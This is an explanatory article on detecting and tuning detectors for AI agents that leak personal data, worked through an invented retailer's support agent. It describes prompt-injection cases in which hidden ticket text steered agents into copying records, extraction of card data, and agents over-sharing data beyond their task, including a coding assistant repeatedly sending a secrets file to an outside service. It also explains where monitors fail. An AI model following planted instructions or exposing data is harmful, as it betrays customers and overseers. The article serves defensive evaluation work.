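# Detecting attempts by AI agents to leak personal data, and tuning the detectors against false alarms

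## How an AI agent can leak personal data, and how a detector can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools. It can query a database, send an email or fetch a web page, then use the result to choose its next step. An agent that can both read people's records and send messages can pass personal data to someone who has no right to it. A detector is any rule or model that flags a text, a single action or a whole task as a suspected leak. It has to catch real leaks without flagging the ordinary emails and lookups that are part of the agent's job.

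The running example is an invented retailer whose support agent has tools for looking up customers, sending email and making web requests. A customer writes that her parcel has not arrived. The model cannot open a database, so it writes a request that names the lookup tool and supplies her customer number. Ordinary software executes the request and returns the result as text. The request is a tool call and the returned text is a tool output. The agent reads the output, makes a web request to the courier's tracking page, reads the page and emails the customer a new delivery date. The web request and the email are outbound calls, meaning tool calls that send content to a recipient outside the agent's own system. All the messages and tool calls for this complaint make up a session. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents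 a session as a sequence of steps that a detector can work from, each with a tool's name, the values the agent gave it and the text that came back.

### What counts as personal data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines personally identifiable information (PII) in two parts in its guide SP 800-122 (2010). The first part is any information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, such as a name, a social security number, a date and place of birth or a biometric record. The second is any other information that can be linked to a person, such as medical, educational, financial and employment information. The definition in Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is at least as broad. It covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including someone who can be identified indirectly through location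 data, an online identifier or facts about their physical, economic, cultural or social identity.

Both definitions cover more than numbers in a fixed format, so a detector that searches only for those will miss some personal data. A card number has a format that software can search for, but a note in the retailer's database reading "returned the maternity dress, please send nothing to the home address" does not. Next to a name, that note is personal data, and most people would rather have their card number leaked, since a bank can replace it. A stranger can't tell who placed an order from its number, but the retailer can easily link it to the buyer. Even a sentence with no name in it can identify a person if it mentions her job and a small enough village.

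The definitions also don't cover who is entitled to receive the data, which a detector needs to take into account. A customer's address is personal data, but including it in an email to that customer isn't a leak. A detector should therefore look for exfiltration attempts, which are tool calls or answers that would pass personal data to a recipient not entitled to it. An attempt counts even if it fails, for example because the email bounces.

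### Three ways a leak starts

The simplest way to get an agent to leak personal data is to ask it for someone else's. For example, a caller impersonates a customer and asks the retailer's agent for that customer's order history.

Something similar happened in 2026, when outsiders exploited a vulnerability in Meta's AI-assisted account recovery system for Instagram, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to the Attorney General of Nebraska. Krebs on Security (2026), drawing on a video the hackers released, reports that the attacker asked the support assistant to attach a new email address to an account, and the assistant sent a password-reset code to that address. The Office of the Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people affected by the incident, which began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31, 2026. The true number may be lower because, SecurityWeek reports, Meta's lawyer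 told the office that some of the counted resets may have come from the rightful owners. According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*, the intruders most likely took the data inside the accounts.

How much of this was the language model's fault is debatable. According to CyberInsider, Meta maintains that the recovery platform worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate code path. The Decoder reports that the flaw allowed reset links to be sent to arbitrary, unverified addresses. Either way, the leak would be hard to catch with a detector that searches outgoing text for personal data, because the harmful message contained only a reset code and the personal data left later, through an ordinary account login.

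A test by the security company Tenable is closer to the retailer example. Its researchers built a travel-booking agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, loaded it with fake customers and card details, and extracted the card details with a few simple prompts. SecurityBrief UK reports that they had explicitly told the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing anything. A model may not follow a rule that exists only as text in its instructions, and the database behind this agent would still return every record.

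A leak can also start with indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text where the agent will read it. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) explains that language models take in plain text without a clear mechanism for telling instructions from data. An instruction inside a product review or a support ticket can therefore redirect an agent that was asked only to summarise the text. The user who started the session may have had no part in the attack.

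AppOmni, a company that sells security monitoring for business software, demonstrated this on ServiceNow's Now Assist, a set of AI agents that handle workplace support tickets. Its researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's. That user filed a ticket with instructions hidden in the description field. When an administrator later had an agent process the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and called on a second agent with wider powers. The agents copied the contents of a ticket the user could not read into the one he had filed. They ran with the administrator's privileges, so the access controls that blocked the user did not stop them. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

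The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November. ServiceNow replied that the system was operating as designed, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, and then updated its documentation and warned customers about the risk. AppOmni sells a product to protect against this problem, and it chose the configuration it attacked. The test is good evidence that the attack works, but it doesn't show how often anyone tries it.

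Some leaks involve no attacker. The agent shares too much because that is the easiest way to finish the job. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a case that the security vendor NordLayer says its monitoring product uncovered. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to one access token in a configuration file. The file also held production passwords and a token for an internal human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service. The vendor's finding has no independent confirmation. The leak exposed credentials rather than customer records, but the human resources token could give access to a lot of personal data.

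A leak at the retailer would be more ordinary. The courier needs a name, an address and a phone number, but the agent emails the complete customer record, including purchase history. Nobody planted instructions or lied, so a detector that looks for signs of manipulation would miss the leak. A detector could find it by comparing the content of the email with what the courier needed.

### The ways out

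Email is the obvious way for an agent to leak data. Web requests are less obvious because people think of them as reading, but a web address can carry text, and whoever runs the server receives that text as soon as the agent requests the page. An agent can also leak data in its final answer to its user, which is how the card details got out in Tenable's test. A detector attached only to the email tool would have missed that leak and the main AppOmni result, in which data moved from one ticket field to another within ServiceNow. In further tests, Costello did get data out by email.

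Agents can leak secrets through shared files that developers forget about. Apiiro, another security vendor, searched public code repositories for a settings file in which Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code stores the commands that a developer has permanently approved. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro found 2,539 exposed secrets in such files, including the owner password of a medical-records database. Claude Code had saved the password as part of a command, and the file was then added to a public repository. Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories.

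No list of channels is likely to be complete. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration by Check Point Research in which ChatGPT moved one user's email data to another account through an internal service for delivering software packages. Each account's code ran in its own sealed container, but every container could attach notes to items in that service and read notes left by others. OpenAI has since closed the path. The notes were not intended for messaging, and a detector that monitored email, web requests and files would have recorded only an ordinary reply to an ordinary question. Data can also leak through a channel that the retailer has approved, such as its courier's inbox.

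### How often planted instructions work

Most measurements of this come from one test bed, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings in which an agent works: an office with email and calendar, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. Each test pairs a harmless user task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text where untrusted content would normally appear, such as the body of an email. The original release had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of combinations at over 900. Fixed code then checks the simulated world to see whether the email was sent or the money moved, so the result does not depend on another language model's output. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attacker's goal was achieved.

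AgentDojo's data-theft goals involve data that sits in content the attacker controls. Alizadeh and colleagues studied the theft of other data the agent sees while it works, which is the retailer's worry. They used the banking setting, which has 16 user tasks, and planted text asking the agent to email the user's details to an outside address. The attack succeeded in around 20% of tests for most of the six models, and in 40% for the worst, Llama-4 (17B). They then wrote 32 more tasks and ran all 48 on GPT-4o alone, where the average success rate was about 15%.

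The average success rates conceal large differences between types of data. When the planted text asked for details such as an address and an account balance, but not a password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of tests. When it asked only for a password, every model except Llama-4 refused every time. Asking for a password together with one other detail raised the success rate, but mostly because the agents disclosed the other detail. Only GPT-3.5 and Llama-4 disclosed the password itself, in 18.75% and 12.5% of tests respectively. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reluctance over passwords to safety training. If they are right, that training taught the models to protect passwords but taught them much less about protecting home addresses, the kind of data a support agent mostly handles.

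Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's own request involved looking up account information or changing security settings, and less often when it involved payments. This is probably because an instruction to fetch someone's details and send them on looks much like the legitimate work in the first group. The retailer's agent handles almost nothing but requests of that kind, so it is likely to be more exposed to these attacks.

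These figures are out of date. They come from tests of models from 2023 to early 2025 in a simulated bank, and the attacker knew more about the system than an outsider normally would. Evidence on newer models is limited. Abbasi and colleagues state in 2026 that injections still succeed against current models at rates that cannot be ignored, but they give no rate, and the two benchmarks they cite for this appeared in 2024. The AgentDojo runs they analyse also come from models of 2024 and early 2025. The Check Point demonstration shows that a 2026 product could still be steered into giving up a user's email, but not how many attempts that takes. Anyone who needs a rate for a present-day agent should test that agent rather than reuse the 15% or the 20%.

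Alizadeh and colleagues also tested AgentDojo's built-in defences. One was a small classifier that scanned each tool output and halted the agent when it flagged a possible injection. It cut the attack success rate to zero on the 16 original tasks and close to zero on the 48. On the 48, however, the agent also finished substantially fewer of its users' tasks, even in runs with no attack, where every halt is a false alarm.

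### Four outcomes and three rates

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose the retailer tests one on 1,000 recorded sessions, of which people have labelled 100 by hand as real exfiltration attempts and the other 900 as harmless. These counts are assumed, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Real attempt | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 98 |
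| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 882 (true negatives) | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real attempts that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags (18 of 900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attempts (80 of 98, or about 82%).

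People often confuse the last two. The detector in this table has an FPR of 2%, but 18 of its 98 alerts, or 18%, are false. In live traffic, where real attempts are far rarer than one session in ten, a much larger share of its alerts would be false.

At the retailer, a miss might be an email that describes a customer's purchases in plain words and goes to someone else's address. Apiiro's search found real misses of this type. Common scanning tools look for the known formats of access keys, so they mostly failed to flag passwords that developers had typed as ordinary words in commands. A false positive might be a flagged email that confirms a customer's own address to her. If the detector only raises an alert, an employee loses a minute. If it stops the email, the customer has to wait for an answer that the agent has already written. A false positive that stops legitimate work in this way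 is called a false block.

Most detectors based on trained models give each item a score and flag it if the score is at or above a threshold. Suppose the counts above come from a threshold of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the detector might flag 90 of the real attempts and 45 of the harmless sessions, for a recall of 90%, an FPR of 5% and a precision of 67%. At 0.9, it might flag 60 real attempts and 3 harmless sessions, for a recall of 60%, an FPR of 0.3% and a precision of 95%. Each pair of recall and FPR is called an operating point. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attempts, so reducing both requires a better detector.

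The rates mean little unless we know whether they are per tool call or per session. If each session has thirty tool calls and errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless calls will wrongly flag about 45% of harmless sessions. The 20 misses are known only because people labelled the recordings beforehand. In live traffic a miss produces no alert, and the retailer may first hear of it from the customer whose data was leaked.

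## Deciding what counts as a violation, where to look for it and what to do on a match

A detector can't reliably tell a leak from legitimate use by the text alone, however well it recognises personal data, because the two can match word for word. An email telling a customer that her parcel is going to 14 Mill Lane is useful work, but the same email sent to a stranger would be a leak. The simplest rule for the retailer, flagging every outbound call that contains personal data, would therefore flag most of the agent's useful work.

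### Contextual integrity

A better test comes from the theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information violates privacy only when it breaks the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects her doctor to know her diagnosis but would be alarmed if an advertiser did. Nissenbaum (2004) used the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to argue that public surveillance violates a right to privacy.

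Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters: the data subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass). The condition might be that the subject consents, the recipient keeps the information in confidence or a law requires the disclosure. She cites a US health-privacy rule under which a healthcare provider may disclose psychotherapy notes to the patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved it first. A rule that people may always see their own data is therefore not safe in every setting.

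Nissenbaum argues that a description which leaves out a parameter is ambiguous, and reports that two large survey studies support this by showing that people interpret such descriptions differently. If the retailer's rule is only "do not share addresses with third parties", employees labelling test data will disagree about whether an email to the courier is a leak, and the detector's measured error rate will partly reflect that disagreement.

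She does allow a designer to fix a parameter that stays constant in the given circumstances. In the six invented flows below, the sender is always the retailer's agent, so the table leaves out the sender.

| Information and its subject | Recipient | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's delivery address | The same customer, at the email address on her account | She asked where her parcel is going | Permitted |
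| A customer's delivery address | An email address that someone typed into the chat | That person has not proved who they are | Violation |
| A customer's name, address and phone number | The courier | The courier needs them to deliver | Permitted |
| A customer's purchase history | The courier | The delivery does not require it | Violation |
| A note that a customer is deaf | The courier | It would help the driver, but she told only the retailer | Disputed |
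| The new address of someone who moved before a gift arrived | The friend who bought the gift | The buyer paid and wants to know where it went | Disputed |

Reasonable people can differ on the last two. The deaf customer may have mentioned her deafness so that the driver wouldn't just ring the bell and leave. But it is health information, and she never agreed to the retailer passing it on. In the gift case, the buyer has a fair claim to know that the parcel arrived, but the person who moved may not want this friend to have the new address. For hard cases, Nissenbaum starts from established practice, then asks whose interests the flow of information affects, which ethical and political values are at stake and whether the flow serves the purpose of the setting. Here that suggests sending less. "Please text on arrival" gets the parcel delivered without mentioning deafness, and "delivered on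 Tuesday" answers the buyer without giving an address.

Disputes like these can remain even after careful filtering. For the privacy benchmark in *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged each proposed disclosure from the viewpoints of three people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one relaxed. An item stayed protected only if all three objected to its disclosure. A human annotator then checked 157 of the protected items and agreed that 94.3% of them should be protected. In one disagreement, the annotator thought hotel staff could reasonably receive some of a guest's preferences to provide a more personal service. The retailer's ordinary traffic still contains the hard cases that this filtering was meant to remove, so its labellers will probably disagree more often. The retailer should choose a verdict for each disputed flow before it measures anything.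 Otherwise, labellers will disagree about whether the same alert is a catch or a false alarm.

### When the agent sends more than the task needs

Sending a customer's purchase history to the courier is an example of data over-exposure. The term comes from Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, who define it with four sets of data. D_total is everything the agent retrieved, D_trans is what it sent, D_int is what the user meant it to send and D_nec is what the recipient's task strictly requires. The over-exposed data is

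D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

Over-exposed data is anything the agent sent that came from the retrieved data and was neither necessary nor intended. If the agent emails a customer's complete record to a courier, the name, address and phone number are necessary and the rest is over-exposed.

AgentRaft tests an agent for this fault before launch. It first draws a graph of which tools can pass data to which others. To find these connections, it checks whether one tool's output has a format that another accepts, then asks a language model whether the connection makes sense. It then finds every path through the graph from a tool that reads data to a tool that sends it out, and writes user requests that should make the agent follow that path. Each request asks for only part of the available data, such as the date and amount of a payment from a file that also holds the card number.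 AgentRaft then runs the agent and tracks the unrequested fields from call to call. This tracking can also serve as a live detector. Finally, three language models vote on whether the recipient needed each field that reached it.

Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 real tools, but they tested only four agents, all of which they built themselves and ran on GPT-5.1. AgentRaft found 608 paths in these agents and wrote about five requests for each. On 347 paths (57%), at least one request led to over-exposure. Counted by request, the figure was 1,158 of 3,035 (38%), which is closer to what a single user would experience, since each path had several chances to fail. In those 1,158 runs, 65% of the transmitted fields were over-exposed, which measures how bad a typical failure is, not how often agents fail.

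The graph makes the search more efficient. With 150 requests for the office agent, AgentRaft found 93 of 94 over-exposing paths, while randomly written requests with the same voting found 11. However, 94 is also the number of paths AgentRaft found in its full run on that agent, so the comparison leaves out any paths AgentRaft missed in that run.

The voting results need more caution. People checked the judges' decisions on 400 of the over-exposing requests. Across all four agents, the vote caught 98% of the over-exposed fields and wrongly flagged 16 of 332 necessary ones, a false positive rate of about 5%. For the office agent, Lin and colleagues also tested each of the three models alone, which made 32, 38 and 42 false alarms on about 95 necessary fields, compared with four for the vote.

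A majority vote over those judgments could not produce that result. If only four fields had two or more models wrong, the three models could have made at most 103 false alarms in total, three on each of those four fields and one on each of the other 91. They actually made 112. Either the committee worked under different conditions from the single judges or the counts contain an error. Voting may well reduce false alarms, but the retailer shouldn't expect a drop from 32 to four.

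### How often agents share too much unprompted

Early tests asked agents for data they should protect. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) asked simulated service and sales agents for confidential material, including other customers' contact details and orders. The agents almost never refused. Instructions about confidentiality helped, but often made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks. The models tested are now old, and later benchmarks mostly test whether an agent shares data that nobody asked for.

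*ToolMinimize* (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off. Between 81% and 88% of their tool calls contained at least one unnecessary private item. Adding a privacy instruction lowered the share, but even GPT-4o, which did best, still included such an item in more than a third of its calls.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) ran 15 agents through 117 scenarios in a simulated set of personal apps. In one, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list, and the agent also sends the user's personal shopping. On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios. How well an agent did the task did not predict whether it leaked. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it was supposed to share in 81% of scenarios and leaked in 14%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything in 97% and leaked in 98%.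 An agent can also have a low leak rate because it refuses tasks. One agent leaked in only 19% of scenarios but refused 42% of them, and it leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

Guo and colleagues tested newer models in the AgentCIScope benchmark, running 12 combinations of a model and its agent software on 936 office and travel tasks. Leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The agent software also affected the results. The same Claude model leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent won't leak on that task.

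The agents leaked some types of data much more often than others. On average, they leaked credit-card details in 17.1% of cases and US social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. Alizadeh and colleagues saw a similar gap between passwords and home addresses in older models.

None of these percentages estimates how often a deployed agent over-shares. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made stand-in agents leak, and they describe the result as a stress test for comparing agents. The retailer has to sample its own outbound emails to get a rate. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) is a useful model for deliberate tests. In one of its tasks, the support agent receives a request, framed as coming from a regulator, for the "full package" on a customer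 and has to filter out the protected fields.

Over-sharing could be far more common than attacks, even if its true rate is a small fraction of the benchmark figures. A detector for it would then raise too many alerts for people to handle one by one, and a fair share of them would be correct. That affects where the retailer should place the detector and what should happen when it fires.

### Four places to inspect

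A detector can inspect a session at four points.

| Inspection point | What a detector can check there | What it misses | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Requests for someone else's data and claims about identity | Instructions planted in tool outputs, and anything the agent sends later | The agent turns a customer away before doing any work |
| Tool output | Planted instructions, and records or fields the task does not need | Where the data goes next | The agent loses information it needs or stops halfway through the task |
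| Arguments of an outbound call | The content and its recipient, before anything leaves | Reworded or encoded data, and channels that nobody listed as outbound | A legitimate email or web request goes out incomplete, late or not at all |
| Final answer | Everything the person in the chat is about to read | Data that the agent has already sent through its tools | The customer waits for an answer that is ready |

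At the first two points, the presence of personal data is almost no evidence of a violation, because customers routinely type their own addresses and order numbers, and the lookup tool is meant to return personal data. A detector there should look for manipulation. The retailer can also reduce the tool output by splitting tools that return many fields into narrower ones, as Lin and colleagues recommend. If a delivery lookup returned only a name, an address and a phone number, the agent would have no purchase history to send to the courier.

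The arguments of an outbound call are the best place to judge a flow, because the flow's parameters can be determined at that point. The call contains the recipient and the content, the customer database can identify the subject, and the session record shows whether the person in the chat has proved their identity. ToolMinimize and ArguShield (Fu and Fu, 2026) both intercept calls at this point. ArguShield checks each value in a call separately for where it came from, whether the task warrants it and whether this recipient should have it.

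Checking only the format of a tool call offers little protection. Fu and Fu cite a survey of 2,344 tool specifications in OpenAI's GPT ecosystem, in which 36.9% had at least one loosely constrained text field, such as "notes" or "context". An agent can put almost anything in such a field without breaking the tool's rules.

The retailer also has to decide which calls count as outbound. Guo and colleagues found that data often leaked into shared documents and calendars, as well as WhatsApp messages, so any tool that writes where other people can read should count as outbound.

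A check on outbound calls misses data leaked in the final answer, as in Tenable's test. Fu and Fu exclude final answers from ArguShield's scope, along with shared memory and messages between agents. At the retailer, the final answer goes to whoever is in the chat, so the detector there mainly has to check whose data the answer contains and whether the person in the chat has proved they are that customer.

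### Four responses to a match

When a detector fires, the retailer can log the event, mask the offending data, hold the call for approval or block it. Logging records the match and lets the call proceed, so false alarms don't affect the customer but leaks still get through. Masking removes the flagged value and sends the rest, which suits over-exposure because the courier still gets the address. It works less well against a hijacked agent, since the attacker still receives whatever the detector failed to recognise. Holding delays the call until someone approves or rejects it. Blocking cancels the call, which gives the strongest protection but does the most damage when the detector is wrong.

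The number of false alarms the retailer can accept depends on the response to a match. Suppose its agent makes 10,000 outbound calls a day, nearly all of them harmless. The middle column below lists an assumed daily limit on false alarms for each response, and dividing that limit by 10,000 gives the highest FPR the retailer could accept.

| Response | False alarms the retailer would accept per day (assumed) | Highest acceptable FPR |
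|---|---|---|
| Log | 500 unnecessary log entries | 5% |
| Mask | 200 messages with a detail missing | 2% |
| Hold for approval | 120 holds, or two hours of an employee's time at a minute each | 1.2% |
| Block | 10 messages that never go out | 0.1% |

One detector can support several responses at once, with milder responses at lower scores. The invented detector from the first section had an FPR of 5% at a threshold of 0.5, 2% at 0.7 and 0.3% at 0.9. If those rates applied to single calls, the retailer could log calls at 0.5, where recall is 90%, and mask data at 0.7, where recall is 80%. It could hold calls at 0.9, where recall is 60%, or at a somewhat lower threshold. Blocking at 0.9 would produce about 30 false blocks a day, three times the limit, so blocking would need a higher threshold and would catch fewer than 60% of real attempts.

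The retailer can also choose a response for each flow. A card number going to an unknown address justifies a block. A purchase history going to the courier needs only masking, and the disputed note about deafness could reasonably be held.

ArguShield combines several of these responses. For each value in a call, it releases the value, holds it until the user confirms, or removes it, and it logs every decision. Fu and Fu tested it with four models on 120 invented travel, shopping and healthcare tasks. On the ordinary half of the tasks, the rate at which agents sent values without the required permission fell from 84% to 9%. The agents completed 97% of those tasks when a simulated user approved every held value, and 93% when the user rejected them all. A privacy instruction in the prompt, with no check on the calls, kept leaks at least as low but cut task success to 55–87%, depending on the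 model.

Most of ArguShield's remaining mistakes were overcautious. It wrongly withheld values in 43% of them and asked for needless confirmation in 39%, while only 18% were leaks. The retailer would probably see more needless requests, because ArguShield's relevance check used the benchmark's written criteria for completing each task, and live customer requests don't come with such criteria. When Fu and Fu removed that check, leaks hardly changed but the system asked for confirmation more often. They acknowledge that real users may also reject or misunderstand these requests.

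Asking the user for approval works when the agent acts for that user and handles only their data. At the retailer, the person in the chat may be an impersonator, who would approve everything. A held email containing a customer's address should therefore go to an employee, though an employee who reviews such emails all day may start approving them without reading them. The retailer could instead ask the customer, using contact details that were on her account before the chat began. The Instagram attackers succeeded because the reset code went to an address they had just supplied.

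## Working out how many false alarms are bearable when attacks are rare

An employee who reviews held emails will keep reading them carefully only if enough of the alerts are real. When attacks are rare, even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms.

### Precision depends on the attack rate

All the numbers in this example are assumed. The retailer's agent handles 10,000 sessions a day and makes three outbound calls in each, or 30,000 calls in total. Attackers reach ten of those sessions, and each contains one call that would leak personal data. The other 29,990 calls are harmless. The detector checks every outbound call, with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

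Each day, the detector catches 9 of the 10 leaking calls and flags about 300 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is therefore about 3%.

The general formula follows from the same counting. Let π be the attack rate (the share of calls that are real attempts), R the recall and F the FPR. Out of N calls, πN are attempts, and the detector flags πNR of them. The remaining (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)NF of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N:

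precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

At the retailer, π is 10 in 30,000, or 0.033%. The hypothetical detector in the first section had a precision of 82% when one item in ten was an attempt. With the same recall and FPR, its precision at the retailer would be 1.3%.

The next table keeps recall at 90% and assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert.

| FPR | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Precision | Time spent on false alerts |
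|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 9 | 3% | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 30 | 9 | 23% | 2.5 hours |
| 0.03% | 9 | 9 | 50% | 45 minutes |
| 0.01% | 3 | 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |

For half the alerts to be real, the FPR must be about as low as the attack rate. Better recall hardly helps, since a detector that caught all ten leaks at an FPR of 1% would still have a precision of only 3.2%. The lower rows are optimistic for any single detector, because raising its threshold to cut false alarms would also lower its recall.

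The earlier limits on false alarms were based on 10,000 outbound calls a day. With 30,000 calls, the FPR must be a third as high to produce the same number of false alarms, so a limit of ten false blocks a day requires an FPR of about 0.03% instead of 0.1%.

### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) described this problem for software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Its first example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

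Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 of the million records show an intrusion. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% at the same FPR reduces that share only to 58%. At an FPR of one in 1,000, with each ten records counted as one event, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. His FPR requirement is stricter than the retailer's because attacks are rarer in his example.

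Several of the published detectors that Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement, though a few came close to meeting it. Those systems are long out of date, but the calculation still applies.

He also argues that staff will stop taking alarms seriously if half of them are false. He based this on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, not on experiments with security staff, and called for more research. The 50% figure is therefore a rule of thumb, and the retailer might reasonably accept lower precision if checking an alert is quick and a leak is expensive.

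### What the area under the ROC curve hides

Published tests often summarise a detector with the area under its ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots recall against FPR at every possible threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) equivalently defines the area as the probability that a randomly chosen attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

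Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the attack rate, so the AUROC is the same whether attacks make up half the traffic or one call in 3,000. The AUROC also averages over thresholds the retailer would never use. Suppose a detector catches nothing until its FPR reaches 1% and catches everything above that. Its AUROC is 0.99, but the retailer would have to choose between catching no leaks and reviewing 300 false alarms a day.

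Gao found something similar in a test on AgentDojo. A monitor that read the internal activations of an agent's language model had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single runs, while the alarm rates cover ten runs of each case. The sample was also slightly smaller than the minimum of 40 cases Gao had set. Still, a detector can have a good AUROC and be useless as an alarm. Abbasi and colleagues report one with an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision below 8% at a 2% attack rate.

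In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) recommend plotting precision against recall when one class is rare. This helps only if the test data contain attacks at a realistic rate, or if someone recalculates precision for a realistic rate. In the evaluations Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items.

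An FPR that looks low can still give poor precision when attacks are rare. *StepShield* (2026) reports a precision of 60% for a language model that judges whether agents have gone rogue, with a recall of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. That precision is for a test set in which 8.1% of runs are rogue, a rate the paper calls realistic. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, as at the retailer, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of 1.7%.

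*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting recall at a fixed limit on the FPR, which does not depend on the attack rate. However, its limit is 10% of harmless sessions, which for the retailer would mean about 1,000 false alarms every day. A detector's recall at that limit is therefore little help in judging whether the retailer could use it.

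### How errors build up over a session

A customer cares whether her request gets finished, not how many calls the detector judged correctly. If a session makes three outbound calls, the FPR is 1% per call, and errors are independent, a harmless session has a 0.99³ chance of passing without an alarm. The detector therefore stops about 3% of harmless sessions, or roughly 300 customers a day.

The errors probably aren't independent. If the detector mistakes a customer's new email address for a stranger's, it may flag every email to her. At one extreme, the 300 false alerts all fall on the same 100 sessions, three to a session, and only 1% of harmless sessions stop. At the other, no session has more than one false alert, and 3% stop. According to Gao, with n checks that each have an FPR of p, the rate per session lies between p and np and cannot exceed 100%.

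Clustering would make the reviewers' work easier. If they opened one case per session, they would see about 109 cases a day instead of 309 alerts, and 8% of those cases would be real. But the affected customers would be worse off, because the detector would interrupt them repeatedly.

Longer sessions produce more false alarms, as in the earlier example with thirty calls. The retailer would also get more false alarms if it checked each user message, tool output and final answer as well, even if its agent did no more work. For three independent checks together to stop no more than 1% of harmless sessions, each needs an FPR of about 0.33%.

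*DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter for agents, counts a harmless session as a false positive if the filter intervenes at any step. An FPR of 3% per session could be equivalent to the retailer's detector's FPR of 1% per call.

### Converting alerts into reviewers' time

At an FPR of 1%, finding nine leaks would mean spending 25 hours a day on false alerts, which is more than three people's full working days. One minute per held call, as in the earlier example, is enough to compare the recipient with the customer's account but probably not to read the whole session.

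The retailer can also start from the time it has for reviewing alerts. If one employee can spend two hours a day on them, she can review 24. Nine of those would be real, which leaves room for 15 false alarms, or an FPR of 0.05%. Pramod and colleagues similarly assume a fixed limit on false positives and look for the monitor that catches the most misuse within it.

Axelsson argues that staff would ignore alarms if most were false, even if they had time to investigate every one. If that is right, the retailer needs an FPR low enough that reviewers have time to check the alarms and still take them seriously.

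### When flagging is worth the cost

Suppose a call has a probability p of being a real leak. If the retailer flags it, it pays C_false when the call turns out to be harmless, for an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. If it lets the call through, it pays C_miss when the call is a leak, for an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

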